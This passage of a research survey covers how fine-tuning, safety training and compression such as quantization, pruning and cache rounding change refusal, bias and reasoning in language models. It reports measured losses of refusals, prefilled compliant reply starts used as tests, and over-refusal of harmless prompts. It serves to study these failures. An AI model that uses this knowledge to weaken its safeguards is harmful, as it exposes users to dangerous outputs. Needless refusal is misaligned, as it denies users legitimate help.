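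They also tested whether fine-tuned models tend to return to pretrained behaviour. They saved three checkpoints during one round of SFT, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one of them the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, which resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in overtrained models.

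Neither the theorem nor the rebound test exactly matches the case of harmless fine-tuning. The theorem describes a model that learns from all three sets together, whereas the last stage of a pipeline trains on the last set alone. The rebound test used unsafe answers, which directly train the model to comply with requests it should refuse.

Guo and colleagues' extra safety training provides an indirect check with harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on each of two datasets. In all four cases, models with 256 extra safety examples ended up 4 to 10 points less safe than models with none, roughly as the rebound would suggest. But models with 10,000 extra examples ended up 5 to 26 points safer than those with 256, again in all four cases. That fits the theorem's emphasis on the size of the alignment set better than it fits the rebound. Several of these gaps are no bigger than the spread between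 seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because self-written answers do much less harm than the same number of answers from the original datasets.

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful internally, but that its last layers no longer turn this information into a refusal. They decoded the model's intermediate states layer by layer and found that, after fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose towards the output, but the scores of compliant words rose further. Zhu and colleagues found something similar using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. After reasoning training, one probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but another could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. The 98% may overstate how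 well the model detects harm, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differ in topic and style. Roh and colleagues saw the same gap between detecting harm and refusing in audio models. They expected text models to lose both abilities, but the other two studies contradict this.

The evidence that the damage is in the last layer is weaker. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the log-probability of a refusal is to small changes in each layer's weights. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions had risen only 1.2-fold. But the sensitivity is low when a refusal is very likely and grows as refusal becomes less likely, so the increase could be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause. They also copied the last layer's output from the safe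 model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. That output feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so the swap would have worked wherever the damage began. The smaller effect of swaps at earlier layers is more informative. But Zhu and colleagues found the changes most specific to safety in layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B Qwen model.

Refusals also come back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, it took 50. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the underlying knowledge was intact, but it could also mean that refusing is easy to teach. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten refusal examples to a 7B reasoning model.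 Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions it answered fell from 100% to 51.8%. Fast recovery is good evidence for intact routing only if the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look dangerous.

If the weights or internal signals that produce refusals also serve other abilities, a developer cannot simply freeze the safety part. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who switched off neurons involved in both safety and reasoning and found that both got worse. Zhu and colleagues' own measurements suggest a partial overlap. For each layer, they computed a safety direction (the average difference between the model's internal states after refusals and after compliant answers) and a reasoning direction (the same difference for correct and incorrect solutions). The two directions opposed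 each other from the middle layers onwards. Their cosine was typically about −0.13, but around −0.7 in the last three layers of the 7B model. So most of the change that improves reasoning could in principle avoid the safety direction in the earlier layers, but much less of it could in the final layers. Because these directions describe internal states, they do not directly show which weights could be protected.

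### The safety tax on reasoning models

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 first for reasoning, then for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues reproduced a simplified version of this order and measured reasoning and safety at each step.

The researchers started with a 32B Qwen instruct model. For the reasoning stage, they used s1.1-32B, a public model that another team had made from it by supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions. They then trained all its weights for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. SafeChain pairs harmful questions with long reasoning by another model and a safe answer. DirectRefusal, which the researchers assembled, gives a short, fixed piece of "thinking" followed by a refusal. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that a model answered harmfully, as judged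 by a classifier.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7% to 60.4%. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left the harmful score well above 16.7%.

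Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model showed the same pattern with DirectRefusal, losing about 15 points each on GPQA. SafeChain's results were less consistent. A DeepSeek model trained with it lost one point on GPQA, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. A model called LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5.

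Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between capability and safety seems unavoidable when the stages run in sequence. However, training on DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to stop thinking early. The researchers did not train a model on harmless questions with equally short thinking to separate the two effects.

### Can better training remove the tax?

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety data does so much damage because other models or people wrote it in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. They therefore had the model rephrase each reasoning trace and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original when the new version was too long or commented on the rewriting task. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the reasoning average of the 7B version of s1.1 from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased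 data lowered it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rephrased data. Rephrasing helped much less with the STAR-1 safety dataset, where it raised the final reasoning average from 40.7% to only 44.1%.

They also kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rephrased. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rephrased examples to 66.4% when all were rephrased. In a separate experiment, what appears to be the same training on 600 original examples gave 16.4%, so single runs are again unreliable for estimating exactly how much accuracy is lost. But the gain from rephrasing is much larger than the difference between those two runs.

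Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the model write the safety data from scratch. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answer, and discarded any response that a safety classifier rejected. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and trained an adapter on the remaining responses, together with the model's own answers to harmless prompts.

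The method rests on a short piece of mathematics. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, α the probability that one of its responses passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any distribution r of safe responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the same for every choice of r, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. So the model's own safe responses are the smallest possible change that meets the filter. If a quarter of its responses pass, that change is log 4, or about 1.39. Responses from another model add to it. The instruction to refuse also shifts the distribution a little, but without it few harmful prompts yield usable answers. On Qwen3-8B, a version of the method without the instruction made the model no safer.

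Training a 4B Qwen3 model on safety data it had written itself cut its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6% and raised its average reasoning score from 74.5% to 77.2%. The same method cut an 8B DeepSeek model's harmful response rate from 52.3% to 27.1% and left its reasoning score almost unchanged, at 67.7% before and 67.6% after. To test whether the source of the data mattered, the team trained two models of similar size on each other's self-written safety data. A 1.7B Qwen3 model lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on data from a 1.5B DeepSeek model. However, Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved after training on safety data from larger models.

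Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, replaced most of the SFT with RL. The model earns separate rewards for assessing in its reasoning whether a request is safe, for producing nothing malicious, for giving an answer consistent with that assessment, and for being useful. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but the checker is another language model, GPT-4o, working from written guidelines. Training also includes reasoning problems. When the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

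g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

The projection prevents a loss of reasoning only to a first approximation, since curvature can still cause damage. In a 7B DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The projection contributed little to this result, since removing it lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 33.7% to 32.5%.

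The average changed only slightly, but safety training had larger drawbacks. The LiveCodeBench score was 39.8% before safety training. The safety scores also match those of a version that wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7% in the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced false refusals to 22.3% but lowered safety scores by about three points.

Zhu and colleagues intervene earlier, during the reasoning training, and prevent the decline in safety, so no later repair is needed. They add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared distance that the model's internal state moves along the safety direction, averaged over selected layers. In the 7B Qwen model, the harmful response rate after reasoning training was 11.3% with the penalty and 25.3% without it. In the 3B model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 failed because the movement continued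 in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered the rate from 20.3% to 10.0%.

However, the models trained with the penalty missed much of the intended benefit of reasoning training. Both scored lower on GPQA than before any reasoning training, by 3.8 points for the 3B model and 2.0 for the 7B. The 7B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 10.4% to 15.0%, but the penalty made it safer largely by suppressing the long thinking that the training was meant to teach.

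The amount of change to the weights seems to matter as well as the source of the data. Several teams trained on DirectRefusal as written, with very different results for reasoning:

| Study | Model | Weights trained | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | All | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | All | 68.4 | 47.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | All | 57.8 | 18.5 |
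| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Adapter | 67.7 | 62.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Adapter | 76.1 | 78.0 |

The averages cover different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The two 32B results differ even on a test they share, MATH-500, where accuracy after what appears to be the same training was 48.8% in one study and 74.4% in the other. The adapters also improved safety less, and the Qwen3 model still gave harmful responses to 24.4% of HarmBench prompts. A smaller update may therefore reduce the safety tax partly because the model learns less from the safety training.

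Xie and colleagues' adapter runs suggest that suitable data can avoid this compromise. Training an adapter on the original DirectRefusal data left the 7B model's average safety score unchanged at 38.3%. Training on the rephrased data raised it to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. This result needs repeating, because it is odd that training on the original data did not change the safety score at all.

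These results suggest that the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues measured came mostly from the data and the training method, not simply from safety and reasoning competing for the model's capacity. The 4B Qwen3 model became much safer without losing reasoning ability, and its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. The results don't show that a model could reach near-perfect refusal without side effects, since several of the safest models here got worse at programming or refused requests needlessly. The remedy that takes the fewest resources, having the model write its own safety data, also depends on earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues note that it works only if the model still has some knowledge of what to refuse, which a base model may never have had.

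## Does compression make a model less safe?

Compression can make a model less safe, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals. Rounding the weights to between 5 and 8 bits has done little harm to safety in most tests. At 4 bits the result depends on the model and the rounding method, and some compressed models refuse more harmful requests than the originals.

### Models that kept their quality and lost their refusals

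People who compress a model often check only its general quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good quality scores can justify skipping the safety tests. The study covers six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, each in the highest precision available, and 45 compressed copies, for a total of 51 versions. Each version answered 735 quality prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts, which included harmful requests and questions about truthfulness and bias. The quality scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference text and how coherent it is. A 12B Gemma model judged the safety answers.

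The compressed copies came in three kinds: GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ. GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers, with versions from about 8 bits per weight down to 2. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the strongest signals and protects them from rounding error. GPTQ and AWQ both rely on sample text, and Kadadekar used both at 4 bits.

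Kadadekar calls a combination "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points from the original while its refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition. A tenth, the last row here, narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
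| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies are on this list. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. The GGUF copies did much better. By the judge's labels, no GGUF copy at 4 bits or more changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, although one of the six 4-bit copies still failed Kadadekar's wider checks. The largest GGUF change was 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ.

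In this data, the compression method mattered more than the number of bits, but the methods were not tested under the same conditions. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in others, and differences between programs, such as how they format a prompt, can affect refusals. A 1B model's quality score also rose by 8 points after rounding, which is odd and suggests that something else may have changed too.

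Kadadekar also correlated each quality score with each safety score within each model. For all 36 pairs of scores, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others, so no quality score reliably tracked safety. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each correlation rests on only a handful of copies, and six correlations of pure noise would have mixed signs 31 times out of 32. The hidden-danger cases are more convincing, because a single copy that passes the quality test after losing most of its refusals is enough to show that the test can't safely replace a safety test.

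Kadadekar tried four measurements of the models' internals, and none identified the dangerous copies. They were the model's uncertainty about its first token, the drift in its confidence, the direction in its internal states associated with refusal, and the rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction barely moved in any copy (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97), even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. The rounding error was 1.39 times as large in the safety-related neurons as in others, but this ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless copies.

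Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Copies that refused less also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four such changes flagged all ten cases in the table and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar tuned the index on those same 45 copies. Computing it also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, which a developer can judge directly instead.

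No human checked the safety labels. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and left all ten cases unchanged. The prompts were all single requests in English. No model was larger than about 7B parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Smaller effects, and models that refuse more

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 1B did not refuse by only 0.4 points. The requests came from AdvBench, which Kadadekar also used, but refusal rates in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies fell by 62 and 68 points. The rounding method may explain the gap, since Abbas and colleagues used NF4, which, unlike AWQ and GPTQ, needs no sample text. The software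 and the scoring also differed, however, and comparing the two studies cannot separate these causes.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. At 4 bits, four of them refused significantly less, and the refusal rates of the other four changed by at most 1.2 points. SmolLM2 1.7B had the largest drop, at 18.5 points. At 8 bits, only that model changed significantly, and its refusal rate rose by 10.2 points.

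Part of a measured loss can come from the tool that detects refusals. Suppose a model refuses a share π of requests, and a detector recognises a share s of the real refusals and correctly passes a share c of the other answers. The measured refusal rate is then

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If the model refuses 60% of requests both before and after compression, and the detector never mistakes another answer for a refusal, the measured refusal rate depends only on s, the share of refusals the detector recognises. A compressed model might phrase its refusals differently, so that the detector recognises 70% of them instead of 80%. The measured rate would then fall from 48% to 42% with no change in what the model refuses.

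To check their detector, Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 answers, deliberately including known failures of a keyword search of the kind common in this field. That search found only a third of the refusals in the sample. It missed refusals from one model family, for example, because they used a curly apostrophe that the keywords did not match. A corrected search found 80%. By that corrected search, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits across the eight models. After adjustment to the human labels, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6. The human labels are also uncertain, because the two people often disagreed before settling on final labels.

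Effects can also go in both directions within one model. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared three compressed copies of Qwen3 4B with the original, and use the title phrase for the uneven way in which its abilities and safeguards declined. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Original | 8-bit | AWQ (4-bit) | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
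| Deceptive behaviour (DeceptionBench) | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary requests answered well (WildChat) | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |

The AWQ copy fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, and the plain 4-bit copy fulfilled more. Neither result is firm, because with 300 prompts and a single run per test, a difference of up to about 6 points on SORRY-Bench could be chance. The 11-point rise in deception is much less likely to be chance. In a separate test with 426 prompts and a different judge, the plain 4-bit copy fulfilled 44.1% of harmful requests and the original 35.9%, which makes it more plausible that the plain 4-bit copy really does refuse less often.

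The smaller Qwen3 1.7B seemed to fare much worse, but its apparent loss of safety may be mostly a loss of coherence. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that 42% of the compressed model's answers were incoherent, which they defined as having repeats make up more than 30% of an answer's three-word sequences. Since the judge counted only 22.4% of answers as not fulfilling the request, at least 19.6% of all answers must have been incoherent but still counted as fulfilling it. The compressed model's score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so a quality check would have caught the damage.

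Like compression, sampling temperature can change between a safety test and everyday use. It controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Prasad and Pal (2026) varied precision and temperature together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. According to Abbas and colleagues, they found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models, and that temperature had larger effects.

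Raising the temperature can make a model's individual decisions less consistent without making it more compliant on average. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's decision flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet compliance across the four models tested was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the answers had become less coherent. This is another reason to use the same sampling settings when comparing a compressed model with the original.

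These disagreements are typical of the field. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier audits found effects in opposite directions for different models and methods. The next section covers the paper's experiment comparing rounding with other errors of matched size.

### What pruning does to refusal and bias

Pruning seems to be riskier than moderate quantization. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, pruned a 13B LLaVA model, which takes images as well as text, using the Wanda method. They tested it on a set of 420 harmful inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the answers into genuine refusals, incoherent text and compliance. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The last column here leaves out the incoherent answers. All figures are percentages:

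| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 39 |
| 10% sparsity | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 38 |
| 20% sparsity | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 | 36 |
| 30% sparsity | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 | 33 |
| 50% sparsity | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 28 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 35 |

As sparsity rose from 30% to 50%, genuine refusals fell by almost ten points and incoherent answers rose nearly sixfold. Compliance also fell, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have rated the most damaged model as the safest. Among coherent answers, refusal declined more steadily, so the sharp drop mostly reflects a loss of coherence. Rounding the weights to 4 bits harmed refusal about as much as pruning 20% to 30% of them, but saved far more memory. The model refused only 39% of harmful requests before compression, and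 one with stronger safety training might behave differently.

Elluru and colleagues also pruned only the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% after they pruned random components. So there was no small group of safety components that a developer could protect by not pruning them.

Compression affects bias less consistently. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, gave three models 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test, five times each. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The stereotype score is the share of answers that choose the stereotyped option, and random guessing would score 0.33.

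Removing half of Mistral 7B's weights with the pruning method Wanda raised its stereotype score from 0.28 to 0.52, well above guessing. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose by only 3.5%. At the same sparsity, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini kept almost the same stereotype scores, although their perplexity rose by 46.5% and 27.6%. The change in perplexity was therefore a poor guide to the change in stereotype score for these three models.

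At 70% sparsity, all three models scored between 0.33 and 0.41. Rath and Maliakkal found that the pruned models chose the stereotype at least once in five runs on 48% to 59% of the questions where the original had never chosen it. They interpret this as new bias, but much of it could be guessing, because a model that guessed independently in each run would choose the stereotype at least once on 87% of questions. Mistral's score at 50% sparsity is better evidence of real stereotyping. The pruned models took up as much storage as the originals and ran no faster on the study's Apple hardware, so the pruning had no practical benefit to offset the damage.

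Quantization also did better than pruning in a direct comparison. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four pruning methods and three quantization methods on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Quantization mostly left performance and bias unchanged, while pruning at a similar compression rate clearly degraded the models. Some heavily pruned models had toxicity scores near zero because they no longer produced recognisable language.

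### Why perplexity and accuracy miss the change

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss that pretraining minimises, measured on a test text. It can miss a change in refusals because ordinary test texts contain few harmful requests and a refusal may depend on a single token. Suppose compression lowers the probability of a refusing first word from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises that of a compliant one from 0.45 to 0.55. A model that always picks the most probable word will now comply. The loss on the refusing word rises by only 0.2, which barely changes an average over thousands of tokens.

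Accuracy and refusal rates also hide changes because gains and losses cancel out. When Abbas and colleagues rounded Gemma 3 1B to 4 bits, its refusal rate fell by 6.2 points, but its decision changed on 17.7% of requests. About 12% of requests went from refusal to some other answer, and about 6% went the other way. Rath and Maliakkal cite similar results from other teams. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. In a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but average bias scores hardly changed.

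Averages over groups of people can also hide differences in how compression affects bias. Xu and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding raised a 13B Llama 2 model's bias score by 9.4 points for age and lowered it by 1.2 points for combinations of race and gender.

Whether accuracy rises or falls after compression can depend on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues tested SmolLM2 1.7B on HaluEval, where a model must tell correct answers from invented ones. After 4-bit rounding, the model's accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, but fell by 13.6 points when it had to choose a letter. A steady accuracy score under one scoring method is therefore weak evidence that the model has not changed, even in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

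### Efficiency measures that leave the weights alone

A model can also lose refusals even when its weights stay the same. During generation, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Serving software often rounds these results to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested the effect of this rounding on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights (*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*). Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. No number of bits per stored value was safe for every model.

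Context compression replaces a long input with a shorter set of internal vectors. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that compression lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.2% to 36.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 62.8% to 10.9% in a Mistral 7B model, but only from 97.4% to 85.9% in Llama 2 7B. They suggest that the compressor learns to preserve a text's meaning but is not trained to keep the features that trigger a refusal. They made the test deliberately severe by compressing the entire request, whereas most such systems compress only a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text.

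Batching, in which a server processes several requests together, has a much smaller effect. It can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) initially found that batching changed the safety label in 0.51% of cases, but a manual review reduced the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, changes towards refusal were about twice as common as changes towards compliance. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 labels changed with the standard software and none with a version designed to give the same results for any batch. Batching matters more for LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. Abbas and colleagues tested six models, and in each, the number of answers changed by rearranging the batch was between 57% and 119% of the number changed by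 the 8-bit rounding.

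## Why does quantization change refusal in some models and not others?

Some 4-bit copies refuse fewer harmful requests than the original model, and others refuse more. Perhaps any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding affects refusal, and whether refusals rise or fall depends on the model. Or the effect may depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, in which case two 4-bit copies of the same model could change in opposite directions. To test these explanations against each other, Ege Kaya gave models errors as large as the rounding errors but arranged differently (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, November 2026).

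The study covers three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya fixed the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the relevant data, but the plan was stored in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask to see the dated record.

### How often labels change for no reason

Kaya tested refusal in two ways. In the forced-start test, a model gets one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and has to continue that reply. In the free-start test, it gets a disguised request from WildJailbreak and begins the reply itself. Another model then judges whether the reply complies with the request.

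The models always chose the most probable token, and rerunning the same weights reproduced the same text every time. Even so, 8-bit rounding, which barely affected the models' predictions on ordinary text, altered most of the replies and some of the labels. These are the forced-start results, compared with the 16-bit original:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit: replies identical to the original's (%) | 8 | 35 | 7 |
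| 8-bit: labels changed (%) | 9.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 8-bit: net change in harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: labels changed (%) | 18.0 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| 4-bit: net change in harmful replies (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies changed up to a tenth of the labels, but about equally in both directions, so the overall rates hardly changed. Kaya's explanation is that many forced-start replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance that changes one early token can switch the rest of the reply from one to the other. Random sampling has a similar effect. Two sampled runs of the original model got different labels on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5 and 18.9% for Llama.

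A changed label on a single prompt is therefore no evidence that quantization had an effect. Kaya's tests check whether, across all the prompts on which the original and the quantized copy got different labels, more labels changed in one direction than in the other. If rounding had no overall effect, the changes should split about evenly.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The original Llama model complied with 45.0% of the 400 free-start prompts that Kaya had held back for the final test. The 4-bit copy complied with 41 fewer, a drop of 10.3 points. There were 54 prompts where only the original complied and 13 where only the copy did. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. The 8-bit copy's compliance did not change significantly.

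The 4-bit copy had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% compared with 9.5%), although this comparison was not planned in advance.

Qwen2.5 changed in the other direction, and only in the forced-start test. The judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which model produced each reply, and estimated a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). Most of the difference seems to come from replies cut off at the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge did not.

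Llama showed no shift in the forced-start test, and Qwen2.5 showed none in the free-start test. Llama's 10.3-point drop on the free-start prompts shrank to an insignificant 1.3 points when Kaya began its replies with "Sure, here is". So whether a 4-bit copy seems more or less safe can depend on whether the model or the tester writes the first few words of the reply.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test, but quantization may have made it slightly more compliant. The 4-bit copy's compliance rate was 3.8 points higher on both the free-start prompts and SORRY-Bench, and its refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style requests was 8.6 points lower. In an earlier trial on 200 prompts, free-start compliance had risen by 10.0 points, so small pilots can exaggerate such effects.

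### Imitating the rounding error

Write W for a matrix of weights and E for its rounding error, the difference between the rounded weights and the originals. The 4-bit copy is then W + E. Kaya built other versions of the two models that had shifted. One subtracted the error instead of adding it (W − E). Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of the same size in every row. Two more added half or twice the real error. The table gives the change in compliance, in points, for each model in the test where it had shifted:

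| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error with its sign flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama. They did not reproduce the effect of real rounding, which suggests that the models do not have a fixed response to any disturbance of this size. Flipping the sign of the real error also flipped the sign of the estimated effect. Neither flipped version differed significantly from the original model, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The change in compliance was close to linear across the four scaled versions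 of the real error (−1, ½, 1 and 2).

Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. That seems right about the direction, but it does not show that rounding errors as a class affect refusal differently from random errors. Some of the random errors moved Llama by six or seven points. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real copy less than two standard deviations from their average, compared with nearly three for Qwen2.5. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors, so the effect of Llama's real rounding error could fall within the range that random errors produce. The shuffled errors also averaged −4.8 points for Llama, almost half the real shift, so Llama may have a mild tendency to refuse more when disturbed.

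Qwen3-4B's refusal rate moved much less. Kaya applied the flipped error, two shuffled errors and one Gaussian error to the model in the forced-start test, and all four results were within 1.1 points of the original. A model's properties may therefore determine how far its refusal rate can move, and the particular error may determine the direction.

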